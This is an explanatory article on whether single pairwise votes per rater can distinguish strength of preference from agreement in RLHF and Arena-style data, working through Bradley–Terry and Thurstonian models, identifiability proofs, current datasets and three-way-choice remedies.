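# Can strength of preference be told apart from agreement when each rater votes once?

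## What do strength of preference and agreement mean, and what does a vote record?

In a pairwise comparison, a person, called a rater, looks at a pair of items and picks one. Each choice is a vote. Psychologists have used the method for about a century, and developers of AI language models now rely on it to learn which answers people like.

Suppose that 1,000 raters each vote once on the same pair of items, and 700 pick the first. Perhaps all 1,000 mildly prefer the first item, and each would pick it about seven times in ten if asked repeatedly. Or perhaps 700 firmly prefer the first item, 300 firmly prefer the second, and nobody would ever answer differently. The vote share, meaning the proportion of votes for the first item, is 70 percent in both cases. But if a developer serves the first item to everyone, the raters in the first case lose almost nothing, while 300 raters in the second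 case get an item they would reject every time.

### From votes to scores

Most preference votes on AI systems are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe its usual stages. Raters first compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and tune the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

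On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the visitor's four choices: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Other collectors use graded scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better." Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces these votes to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

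The standard way to turn those choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that A beats B to

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Rearranged, this says that the log odds of a win equal the score gap:

log(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B).

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 70 percent share gives 0.85, and a 90 percent share gives 2.20. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training on such data brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the pooled choice probabilities, and matches them exactly if some set of scores can do so. The reward model therefore assigns the same gap of 0.85 to the mild population and to the firm one. In the firm population, the gap mostly reflects how many people are on each side, although it looks like a measure of how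 much better the first item is.

### Choice probability, agreement and two senses of strength

A rater's choice probability, p, is the probability that this rater picks the first item if asked afresh. Because p can differ between raters, a population has a distribution of p. In the mild population, every p is 0.7. In the firm one, p is 1 for 70 percent of raters and 0 for the rest. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automated raters, sets up the problem this way and defines the population's preference as the average of p across raters. The vote share estimates only this average. The average equals the fraction of people who prefer the first item only if every rater has a fixed opinion.

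Why would p ever lie strictly between 0 and 1? Random-utility models answer that a rater sees the difference between two items through some noise. Write d for the rater's utility gap, which is how much more the rater values the first item than the second, and s for the size of the random error in the judgment. The rater picks the first item whenever d plus the error comes out above zero. *ABC-Align* (2026) generates artificial votes by exactly this recipe, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. A gap of 0.25 is then half a unit of noise, and the simulated rater picks the better item 69 percent of the time. In general

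p = F(d/s),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, scaled to a standard size. A normal F gives the Thurstonian model, in which each item's utility has a normally distributed random part and the rater picks the higher draw. A logistic F gives Bradley–Terry. Some authors write the noise as a multiplier instead. In the simulations of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a parameter β multiplies the score gap and stands for the quality of the annotation. It plays the role of 1/s: at β = 0 the votes are coin tosses, and as β grows without limit they become perfect.

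The formula depends only on the ratio d/s. If d and s both double, p stays the same, so no number of choices could reveal the change.

Agreement, or consensus, is the share of raters who lean the same way, meaning that each rater's own p lies on the same side of one half. It is 100 percent in the mild population and 70 percent in the firm one. Strength in noise units, d/s, is the kind of intensity that choices can reveal. For a rater with p = 0.7, it is 0.52 under the normal model. Felt intensity is how much the difference matters to the rater, and it need not vary with d/s.

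An invented example shows how strength of preference differs from agreement. Three people compare two answers, A and B, to a question about tapering off a medicine. A patient who is about to start tapering would pay $10 to get answer A, which is more accurate, but the text is technical and the patient's impression of it varies widely. The other two are copy editors who care only about layout. Each sees the difference at a glance and would pay ten cents for the layout they like, but one prefers A's and the other prefers B's. Willingness to pay stands in for felt intensity, and the noise in each person's impression is assumed to be normally distributed.

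| Rater | Utility gap d | Noise size s | Strength in noise units d/s | Choice probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | $10.00 | $20.00 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| First editor | $0.10 | $0.05 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Second editor | −$0.10 | $0.05 | −2 | 0.02 |

The patient cares a hundred times as much as either editor but has the weakest preference in noise units. Two of the three lean toward A. If the second editor leaned equally strongly toward A instead, all three would agree, but the size of each person's d/s would stay the same.

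Usage in the literature is looser. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference, and they define strength as the utility difference itself. That matches d/s if every rater has the same noise, as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model assumes. They want to measure strength because an ordering of outcomes is not enough for a system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. That choice also depends on how much better the good outcome is.

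Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement among raters as a proxy for strength in their language-model experiments, but they warn that such proxies are often noisy and confounded. The proxy makes sense if votes divide because individual raters are unsure. In the firm population, it would label the preference weak even though every rater is certain.

### A shortage that more votes do not cure

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. Having too few votes is a different problem, which collecting more votes can solve when estimating a quantity such as the average choice probability. According to *Judging with Confidence*, if that average is p and m raters are drawn independently, the variance of the vote share around p is p(1 − p)/m. When p is 0.7, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points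 with 100 votes and about half a point with 10,000.

No number of votes, however, can determine the absolute level of Bradley–Terry scores. Adding five to every score leaves every gap unchanged, so, as Pukdee and colleagues remark, comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant. This does no harm, because only the gaps matter. When each rater votes once, votes also cannot distinguish a population with mild preferences from one with firm preferences, as a short proof shows, and that limitation is harder to dismiss.

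What an analyst can identify depends on which of four arrangements the collector uses to assign raters to pairs. In the first, each pair gets only one vote in total, so the analyst can't calculate a vote share for that pair and has to use information from similar pairs. In the second, many raters each vote once on a pair, which makes its vote share measurable. In the third, no rater sees a pair twice, but the collector records which votes on different pairs came from the same rater. Unlike anonymous votes, these linked votes can show that the people who chose the shorter answer on one pair also chose it on others. In the fourth, called repeats, the same rater votes again on the same pair. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), a theoretical paper on identifiability in preference learning, treats anonymous votes and same-rater repeats as separate channels of data. One dataset can combine several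 of these arrangements.

### What current datasets supply

The largest public collections mostly have one vote per pair of responses. In a 2025 release of 140,000 conversations from LMArena (2025), the organization behind the Arena website, each row has a single vote, cast by the user on their own conversation. A session identifier groups votes from one continuous conversation, but about 70 percent of votes are the first in their session, and the key fields include no lasting user identifier. Any two popular models meet many times on Arena, but on different prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalog entry for this release, notes that prompts almost never recur across model pairs. A 70 percent win rate for one model over another therefore mixes differences among prompts, differences among people, and any wavering by each person.

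The French government's arena has a similar structure because it protects users' privacy. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 preference votes by February 2026. Users need no account, and the service collects no identifiers beyond short-term session IDs, so no one can follow a rater over time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) drops ties from a later compar:IA release, keeping only decisive votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) does the same with 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, each judged by one user. Removing ties leaves only either-or choices, but it discards the votes of raters who reported no preference.

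Datasets with several raters per pair exist but are uncommon. *Whose Gold?* (2026) needed to compare groups of raters on the same items and could not use two well-known datasets. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 does not include rater identities. MultiPref was suitable because it has 10,461 comparisons, each with two judgments from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per response, but one of its source datasets had only one labeler for most comparisons.

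Infinity-Chat, the most densely rated recent dataset, has 25 independent judgments per example on open-ended prompts. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), who collected them, report in *Artificial Hivemind* that raters often disagreed. If the true average vote on an example is 0.7, even 25 votes estimate it with a standard error of about nine percentage points.

Other datasets have fewer votes per pair, and their collection rules affect the vote shares. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and excluded pairs on which even those three were far apart. Their weighted kappa of 0.89, a measure of reliability, is high partly because of this filtering, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't show how divided the original raters were. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, instead sought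 extra raters when the existing ones had no clear majority. They collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people on 1,350 pairs, with two to six judgments per training pair. Even six votes are too few to distinguish a 70 percent share from an even split with any confidence.

The clearest improvement is in linked votes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its Community Alignment dataset with two older ones. HH, an early Anthropic dataset, does not separate its votes by rater. PRISM does, with a median of 19 comparisons per person. Community Alignment has 3,603 raters, who choose among four responses at a time and made a median of 67 comparisons each. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues present that overlap as a first for preference data, although MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference already had several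 raters per pair. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) is smaller. For each of two tasks, it had 21 evaluators make 100 judgments each on a set of 700 conversations.

Ghafouri and colleagues observe that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice. PRISM contains some accidental repeats, but these are numerical scores for single responses, not votes on pairs. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on their personal history. Ten of its participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier answers hidden. The researchers used these repeats, 7 percent of the 1,047 judgments, to check consistency and left them out of training. Raters in PrivacyAlign could also answer twice, but Tamber and colleagues showed them an AI-written comparison of the two responses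 before the second answer. That answer is not a fresh draw from the same choice probability, because raters had new information and still had their first answer in mind.

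## Why can one vote per rater not tell them apart?

Three populations with the same 70 percent vote share serve as test cases. Population A is the mild population described above, with every choice probability at 0.7, and population B is the firm one, split 70 to 30. In population C, 80 percent of raters have a choice probability of 0.8 and the other 20 percent have one of 0.3, so its raters both disagree with each other and waver.

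### A single vote depends only on the average

Suppose that an analyst draws one rater at random from a large population and asks for one vote. A rater with choice probability p picks the first item with probability p. The analyst doesn't know which rater will turn up, so the chance of a vote for the first item is the average of p over the whole population:

P(vote for the first item) = E[p] = m.

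In population A, m is 0.7. In B it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and in C it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. A vote has only two possible outcomes, so m describes its distribution completely. Once m is fixed, the spread of p, the number of camps and the share of raters who lean each way don't affect that distribution.

Further raters do not help. If the analyst draws them independently and each votes once, the probability of any particular sequence of n votes, k of them for the first item, is

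m^k (1 − m)^(n−k).

The only property of the population that enters this formula is m, so every possible dataset is exactly as probable under A as under B or C. An analyst who initially thinks A and B are equally likely should therefore still think so after a million votes.

It is tempting to look for a clue in the scatter of the votes. Raters in B never waver, so their votes might seem bound to be steadier. They are not. With votes coded 1 and 0, the variance of a single vote is m(1 − m) = 0.21, and it has two parts:

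m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

The term E[p(1 − p)] is within-rater noise, and Var(p) is the variation between raters.

| Population | Raters leaning toward the first item | Within-rater noise | Variation between raters | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 80% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

B has no noise inside its raters, but the luck of which rater turns up makes up for it exactly.

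Polling everyone once does not tell A and B apart either. If B consists of exactly 1,000 people and all of them vote, the count is 700 every time, whereas in A it varies with a standard deviation of about 14. But one poll gives only one count, so the collector would have to poll the same people again to see whether it varies, and each rater would then have voted more than once.

A larger sample only makes the estimate of m more precise. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) considers many people who each have an unknown probability p of answering yes and who each give t answers. One of its examples is a record of whether each of a million people caught the flu in each of five years. Such data depend on the distribution of p only through its first t moments, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power. When each person answers once, the data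 depend only on the mean, however many people answer.

Tian and colleagues also give a lower bound on the error, which they measure by the earth mover's distance. This is how far, on average, probability has to move to turn the estimated distribution of p into the true one. For any method of estimation, there is some population on which the expected error exceeds 1/(4t), where t is the number of answers per person, however many people answer. With one answer each, the bound is 0.25, and the largest possible error is 1. The distance between A and B is 0.42, because 70 percent of the raters have to move by 0.3 and 30 percent by 0.7. Any single estimate is therefore at least 0.21 away from one of them.

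### Many pairs do not help either

Real datasets cover thousands of pairs, but a thought experiment shows that the pattern across pairs still does not distinguish strength of preference from agreement if every vote comes from a different rater and the collector assigns raters to pairs at random.

For any population of raters, however they differ, we can imagine a second population in which all raters are identical. A rater's type is everything lasting about that rater that affects the votes. Before every vote, each identical rater redraws a type at random, in the proportions found in the original population, and then votes as a person of that type would. On every pair, each identical rater's choice probability therefore equals the average choice probability in the original population. As a result, the two populations produce the same datasets with the same probabilities, over all pairs together,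 even though people in the original may disagree deeply and permanently and people in the second have no lasting differences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use one formula for both differences between raters and random error in one rater's judgment. They call anything that affects a vote but is not an input to the reward model hidden context. In their main example, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. The hidden context is the user's income, and perhaps 80 percent of users have high incomes. Elsewhere they let the hidden context be random error, which gives the Thurstonian model. In both cases, the comparison data reflect only an average over the hidden variable. The votes alone therefore could not rule out that every user votes like a high-income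 user 80 percent of the time and like a low-income user the other 20 percent, unlikely as that is.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone stated his equation for a single observer who judges the same pair many times. He then applied it to a group in which each judge compares each pair only once, which treats the group as one person whose judgment varies. He thought this was probably safe for lifted weights. He was less sure about handwriting specimens, and accepted it there provided that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Population B is split in this way, but its votes on a pair are indistinguishable from those of one observer whose judgment varies.

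The problem remains even when an analyst assumes much more about how preferences work. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each response as a list of numerical features and each voter as a set of weights on those features. In the main version of the model, voters make no errors and the collector may ask about any combination of features. One comparison per voter is then enough to find the average weights, and so the response with the highest average utility. But one comparison per voter is not enough to find how much the weights vary, while two are. For example, if half the voters have nearly the same weights and the other half have the opposite ones, every pair splits evenly, whatever the weights are.

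Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same construction for raters with Bradley–Terry noise. Suppose half of a company's raters like long answers and the other half like short ones to the same degree. The company sees a 50–50 split on every pair. It would see the same split if its raters were divided over formality instead, or if they all tossed coins. Further assumptions about the form of the preferences can sometimes rule out such cases, but the answer then depends on those assumptions as well as the votes.

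### What the vote share does limit

The average is not worthless as evidence about agreement. Let L be the share of raters who lean toward the first item, meaning that their p is above one half. Each of them contributes at most 1 to the average, and each of the others contributes at most one half. So

m ≤ L + (1 − L)/2, which gives L ≥ 2m − 1.

If the first item gets 70 percent of the votes, anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of raters could lean toward it. The minimum occurs when 40 percent of raters always pick the first item and the other 60 percent flip a coin, which gives a vote share of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The maximum occurs in Population A, where all raters lean toward the first item.

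This range includes cases in which most raters lean toward the losing item. If 42 percent of raters always pick the first item and the other 58 percent pick it about 48 percent of the time, most raters lean slightly toward the second item, but the first still gets 70 percent of the votes. Only a vote share above 75 percent guarantees that most raters lean toward the winner. Sampling error adds a little more uncertainty, since the floor moves two points for every point of error in the share. With 100 votes, the floor has a standard error of about 9 points.

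One analyst can assume that each rater would give the same vote if asked again, and another that all raters have the same preferences. Both can fit the votes perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence for either assumption.

The vote share sets no useful limit on the average strength of preference. Suppose 80 percent of raters pick the first item 87.5 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent almost never pick it. The vote share is again 70 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group has a score gap of 1.95 in favor of the first item. The smaller group's gap could be −10 or −100 with hardly any effect on the votes, because a probability close to zero can't fall much further. At −10, the average gap over all raters is −0.44, which favors the second item.

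*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this more generally. Without information about who cast which vote, no method can reliably learn which of two responses has the higher average reward. The paper also shows that no M-estimator, a broad class of methods that includes maximum likelihood, can consistently estimate how much the reward gap varies between users.

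### When some raters have no preference

A rater with a choice probability of one half could be wavering between two real preferences, or could have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* allows for both cases and works out exactly what anonymous votes cannot determine.

In its model, a rater who sees a pair prefers the first item, prefers the second, or is in a neutral state. The neutral state covers ties, refusals and items that the rater cannot compare. A rater in that state who has to choose picks either item with equal probability. With votes coded +1 and −1, three quantities describe a population's response to a pair. Mu (μ) is the average vote, equal to twice the vote share minus one, so it is 0.4 at a 70 percent vote share. Tau (τ) is lasting disagreement, the variance across raters of their average answer. Alpha (α), the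 indifferent mass, is the average probability of the neutral state. Because votes are coded from −1 to +1 instead of from 0 to 1, τ is four times Var(p), which gives 0 in population A, 0.84 in B and 0.16 in C.

The theorem states that anonymous votes determine μ and leave open every combination of nonnegative α and τ for which

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

No combination outside these limits is possible. Let a be one rater's probability of the neutral state and v that rater's average vote. Coin tosses in the neutral state average to zero, so |v| ≤ 1 − a. Averaging this over all raters gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α, which is the limit on α. Since v lies between −1 and 1, we also have v² ≤ |v| ≤ 1 − a. The average of v² is τ + μ², so averaging over all raters gives τ + μ² ≤ 1 − α, which is the limit on τ.

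Every combination of μ, α and τ inside the limits can occur. Identical raters give τ = 0 for any permitted α. τ is largest when the raters form three groups. A share α is always neutral, a share (1 − α + μ)/2 always prefers the first item, and a share (1 − α − μ)/2 always prefers the second. Mixing identical raters with these three groups in different proportions gives every value of τ in between without changing μ or α.

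At μ = 0.4, α can take any value from 0 to 0.6, and τ any value from 0 to 0.84 − α. The populations at the extremes of these ranges are very different. When α = 0, they are population A, with τ = 0, and population B, with τ = 0.84. When α = 0.6 and τ = 0.24, 40 percent of raters always want the first item and 60 percent never have a preference, which is the coin-flipping case that set the 40 percent floor. When α = 0.6 and τ = 0, all raters are alike, and each wants the first item on 40 percent of occasions and has no preference on the rest.

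The range of possibilities narrows as the vote share becomes more lopsided:

| Vote share | μ | Smallest share leaning toward the first item | Largest possible α | Largest possible τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.36 |

The ambiguity disappears only when the vote is unanimous. It is greatest at an even split, which could come from raters who are each equally likely to choose either option, from two equal camps with firm preferences, or from people who have no preference at all.

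Adding more pairs does not shrink the region of permitted α and τ values. An analyst can choose any permitted values for each pair separately, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows how to build one population that matches all the choices at once. The construction gives every rater an unrelated trait for each pair. Real people's traits are surely related across pairs, but anonymous votes contain no evidence of this.

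The paper considers a statistical test that uses any number of anonymous votes to decide whether they came from A or B. The votes have the same distribution in both cases, so the test returns B with the same probability, x, whichever population is real. It is wrong with probability x when the truth is A and 1 − x when the truth is B. The two error rates therefore sum to 1, and at least one of them is one half or more.

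At μ = 0.4, for example, an analyst might expect firm camps to give a count very close to 700 out of 1,000, and so declare B whenever the count falls between 690 and 710. This rule is wrong for about 53 percent of samples from A and about 47 percent of samples from B. A narrower window or a larger sample changes the two error rates, but they still add up to 100 percent.

The same argument applies to decisions. A developer might want to average the votes if raters are noisy, offer different answers to different users if raters firmly disagree, and ask a better question if many raters have no preference. When two populations with the same vote shares require different actions, any rule based on anonymous votes takes the wrong action at least half the time in one of them. In a simulation in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a rule given 512 anonymous votes per pair and no other data chose among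 these three actions about as well as guessing.

The paper points out that the fair coin is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that 40 percent of raters have no preference and pick the longer answer, while the other 60 percent split evenly. If the first answer is longer, it gets 40 + 30 = 70 percent of the votes although preferences are balanced, so even μ is a poor guide to what people prefer.

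Even if we knew τ and α, we still wouldn't know how to interpret them. Raters can differ persistently because they hold different values or because they read the instructions differently, and τ includes both kinds of difference. α also combines raters who find two answers equally good with raters who refuse to judge them.

### One vote in total per pair

All of this assumes that many raters vote on each pair, so the analyst at least knows each pair's vote share. When each pair gets only one vote, as on Arena, the analyst must pool votes across different pairs, for instance across all the prompts on which models X and Y were compared.

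Suppose X wins 70 percent of these votes. Populations like A, B and C could each produce that figure, and so could raters whose votes contain no noise and who never disagree about the same pair. Every rater might prefer X's response on 70 percent of the prompts and Y's on the other 30 percent, perhaps because X is better at essays and Y is better at code.

The proof is the same as before, except that the pair is now random as well as the rater. The probability of a vote for X is the average of p over raters and pairs, and the votes depend on nothing else. The variance of 0.21 now combines within-rater noise, differences between raters on the same pair, and differences between pairs, and only the total is known. The result of Tian and colleagues also applies here, with pairs in place of people. One vote per pair reveals the average vote share across pairs but not how much the share varies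 from pair to pair.

A second vote on each pair, from a different rater, would separate variation between pairs from noise and disagreement. If all raters agree about every pair, the two votes always match. If every pair has a 70 percent vote share, they match only 58 percent of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. But that figure is the same for A, B and C, so the second vote would not separate noise from disagreement.

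When a pair has only one vote, a reward model estimates its vote share from votes on similar pairs. At best, the model's estimates match the pooled choice probabilities that Pukdee and colleagues describe. The analyst would then know m for every pair but still could not tell A from B.

An imperfect reward model can also obscure agreement among raters. Suppose raters always prefer the program that runs, but the model cannot detect which programs run. It will then average over pairs it cannot distinguish. If the first program is the one that runs in 70 percent of those pairs, the model will assign each pair a score gap of about 0.85, even though raters were unanimous every time. It would assign the same gap to a mild preference or a divided public.

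## Can a statistical model make up for the missing information?

The proofs so far allow any population of raters. An analyst could object that real preferences have structure. Someone who prefers a to b, and b to c, should prefer a to c by a wider margin than either of those. Votes on connected pairs therefore constrain one another, and those constraints might separate strength of preference from agreement where votes on a single pair cannot. The Bradley–Terry model makes this idea precise enough to test.

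### Three connected pairs

Suppose item a gets 70 percent of the votes against b, and b gets 70 percent against c. If all the votes come from one Bradley–Terry rater, or from many identical ones, the score gaps add, so the odds multiply. The odds of a over c are then 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, so a should get 49/58, or about 84.5 percent, of the votes against c.

Suppose 70 percent of raters always rank the items a, b, c and the other 30 percent always rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 70 to 30, including a against c. With 1,000 votes on that pair, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the analyst can safely reject the hypothesis that the votes all come from one Bradley–Terry rater.

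But that hypothesis assumes both that all raters are alike and that each one chooses as Bradley–Terry describes, and either assumption could be false. Two opposed camps of Bradley–Terry raters, split 70 to 30 and with very large score gaps, would give almost exactly 70 percent on every pair. A single rater would also give 70 percent by redrawing a ranking before each vote, getting a, b, c with probability 0.7 and c, b, a otherwise.

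A good fit is just as ambiguous. Suppose a population has four groups of raters whose rankings never change: 55.5 percent rank the items a, b, c; 14.5 percent rank them a, c, b; 14.5 percent b, a, c; and 15.5 percent c, b, a. Then a beats b with 55.5 + 14.5 = 70 percent of the votes, b beats c with the same share, and a beats c with 84.5 percent. Bradley–Terry fits these votes almost exactly, even though no rater's votes are noisy.

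| Source of the votes | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical Bradley–Terry raters | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| Four camps with fixed rankings | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| Two camps with fixed rankings | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One rater who redraws the ranking | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Votes on connected pairs can rule out some explanations. If every vote follows from some ranking, at least 40 percent of the rankings put a above b and b above c, so at least 40 percent of votes must favor a over c. A share of 30 percent would show that the votes don't come from rankings. But the limit is the same whether each rater keeps one ranking or draws a new one for each vote.

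### Randomness within people and between them

The four camps are one case of a general ambiguity in random-utility models. These models give each item's utility a random part, and the mathematics is the same whether a rater draws that part afresh for each vote or draws it once and keeps it. Thurstone began with the first reading, in which a single observer's judgment varies. Economists often use the second. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) treat utility as random to allow for differences between people. Their co-author Gabriele Farina gives both reasons in MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences*, saying that people differ and that one person's preferences also change from time to time.

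The two readings can predict exactly the same vote shares, as the logit model shows. This model extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several items. It gives each item an average utility plus an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two such draws has a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose each person makes these draws once for every item and from then on always picks the item with the higher utility. The share of people who prefer one item to another then follows Bradley–Terry exactly, on every pair and for any number of items. The model could therefore fit a leaderboard perfectly even if each voter would always make the same choice between any two items.

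The mixed logit model includes both kinds of randomness, since each person has their own lasting utilities and also makes logit errors. If the lasting utilities are the same for everyone, it is the ordinary logit. As the errors shrink toward zero, it becomes a model of people with fixed utilities, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues credit McFadden and Train with showing in 2000. An analyst can therefore use a mixed logit to describe either kind of population, but still needs something in the data to choose between them.

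### What pairs show about correlated utilities

In the population with two camps, people who prefer a to b also prefer b to c, so the utility gap between a and b is correlated with the gap between b and c. If votes on pairs revealed such correlations, they might make it possible to identify the camps.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that votes on pairs cannot determine these patterns in the correlated probit model, a Thurstonian model in which the random parts of different items' utilities may rise and fall together. The utilities of n items are jointly normal, with any averages and covariances. Choices don't depend on the zero point or the unit of utility, so the proof fixes both by requiring that the averages sum to zero, the variances sum to n, and the random parts always sum to zero. It also assumes that the utilities vary in every direction these conditions allow. With three or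 more items, infinitely many combinations of averages and covariances then give the same vote share on every pair.

The vote share on a pair depends only on the average utility gap between the two items divided by the gap's standard deviation across raters. Three items give three such ratios, but the model has four unknowns even after the zero point and unit are fixed, so the vote shares can't determine them all. With n items, the unknowns outnumber the vote shares by n − 2.

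If all items have the same average utility, the votes on every pair split evenly whatever the correlations are. MIT News reports the theorem as showing that two-way comparisons give no information about correlations, which is strictly true in this case. When the averages differ, the votes narrow the range of possible correlations but don't determine them exactly. For example, in a correlated probit model, the table's shares of 70, 70 and 84.5 percent are compatible with any correlation between the a–b gap and the b–c gap from almost −1 to about −0.47.

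The correlations between utilities can be determined if people also choose among three options. In the economist Gerard Debreu's old example, two companies run red buses, a third runs blue ones, and travelers split evenly on every pair. If the three utilities are independent and equally variable, each bus gets a third of the passengers when all three are on offer. If travelers care almost entirely about color, the blue bus gets about half and each red bus about a quarter. Two-way choices alone can't distinguish these cases. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of two-way and three-way choices together determine all the averages and covariances.

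In one of their simulations, all items had the same average utility but their utilities were strongly correlated. Given a simulated person's ranking of four items, a probit model trained on three-way choices correctly predicted the person's preference between two further items 79 percent of the time. A probit model trained on pairs was right about half the time, no better than guessing. On a real dataset in which every participant had ranked every kind of sushi, the model trained on three-way choices was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the model trained on pairs and 66 percent for an ordinary logit. On film ratings, training on three-way choices worked better than training on pairs, but only about as well as the logit.

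Yet the covariances in this theorem are those of total utility, which combines within-rater noise with lasting differences between raters. The passenger numbers would be the same if half the travelers always wanted a red bus or if every traveler wanted one on half of all mornings. Three-way choices show that color matters, but they can't distinguish these two cases if each choice comes from a different traveler.

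Some decisions don't depend on whether people have lasting tastes or passing moods. For a two-item sushi menu, the logit model recommends fatty tuna and regular tuna, while the probit model trained on three-way choices recommends sea urchin and regular tuna. Sea urchin's utility varies widely, and it tends to appeal when fatty tuna does not. A restaurant can use this advice either way, because its guests order on the day. A service that sends each guest the same dish they ordered last time would need to know whether their tastes last.

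### One three-way choice per rater

Chidambaram and colleagues also find that three options are enough where two are not, but for a different quantity. They want to find how the weights that raters put on known features of a response, such as length or relevance, are distributed in the population. Their raters differ in these weights, as the voters of Ge and colleagues do, but choose with logit noise.

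One either-or vote per rater is not enough, as their example of two equal camps, one for long answers and one for short, showed. One choice among three responses is enough, by a theorem that they take from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. It requires that

- the distribution of weights has no very heavy tails, so that its moments determine it;
- the features of each option can vary freely in every direction around zero;
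- the options that raters see are unrelated to their weights.

A third option can help distinguish the long and short camps from raters who choose at random. Suppose that raters choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, and that each step up in length raises the score by 2 for one camp and lowers it by 2 for the other. Raters who prefer long answers pick the long one 87 percent of the time, the medium one 12 percent and the short one 2 percent. For the other camp, the percentages for long and short are swapped. The medium answer therefore gets 12 percent of all choices, compared with 33 percent if all raters chose at random.

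Chidambaram and colleagues compared choices among three options with choices between two, using simulated users who each had one of three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once, and an algorithm then sorted the users into types and trained a language model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models predicted preferences with 58 percent accuracy when users had chosen among three options, compared with 52 and 55 percent when they had chosen between two. For the remaining personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three options, at 63 percent compared with 65. Models trained with the true types and plenty of data reached 71 to 77 percent, so a third option recovered only part of what the algorithm was missing.

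This theorem goes further than the one about correlated utilities, since it separates differences in weights from logit noise. It can do so because the model specifies the form of the noise in advance. The model treats a less noisy rater as having larger weights, so the weights measure strength relative to the noise, not felt intensity. With one choice per rater, the theorem recovers the weights that raters had when they chose. Treating those weights as lasting requires a further assumption, because a rater who switched between liking long and short answers from one question to the next would also pick the medium answer 12 percent of the time.

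### Assumptions that would settle the question

Some assumptions settle the question, such as that raters never waver or that they are all identical. A weaker assumption is that each rater follows Bradley–Terry with their own fixed scores. Shares of 70 percent on all three pairs would then prove that raters differ. But shares that fit identical raters would not prove that the raters are identical, because the long and short camps also satisfy this assumption, and they produce the same even splits as identical raters with no preference.

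An assumption about the size of the noise can also be enough. Suppose all raters value money equally, and the collector attaches a payment to one item of a pair, varying the amount from rater to rater. The votes then give the distribution, in dollars, of raters' lasting utility gaps plus the noise. Suppose this total is normal with a standard deviation of $5. If the noise is normal, independent of the gap and has a standard deviation of $3, the lasting gaps have a standard deviation of $4, since 3² + 4² = 5². If there is no noise, the lasting gaps have a standard deviation of $5. If the noise accounts for the full $5, everyone has the same gap. The votes are the same in all three cases, so only the analyst's assumption about the noise determines how much disagreement the analysis finds.

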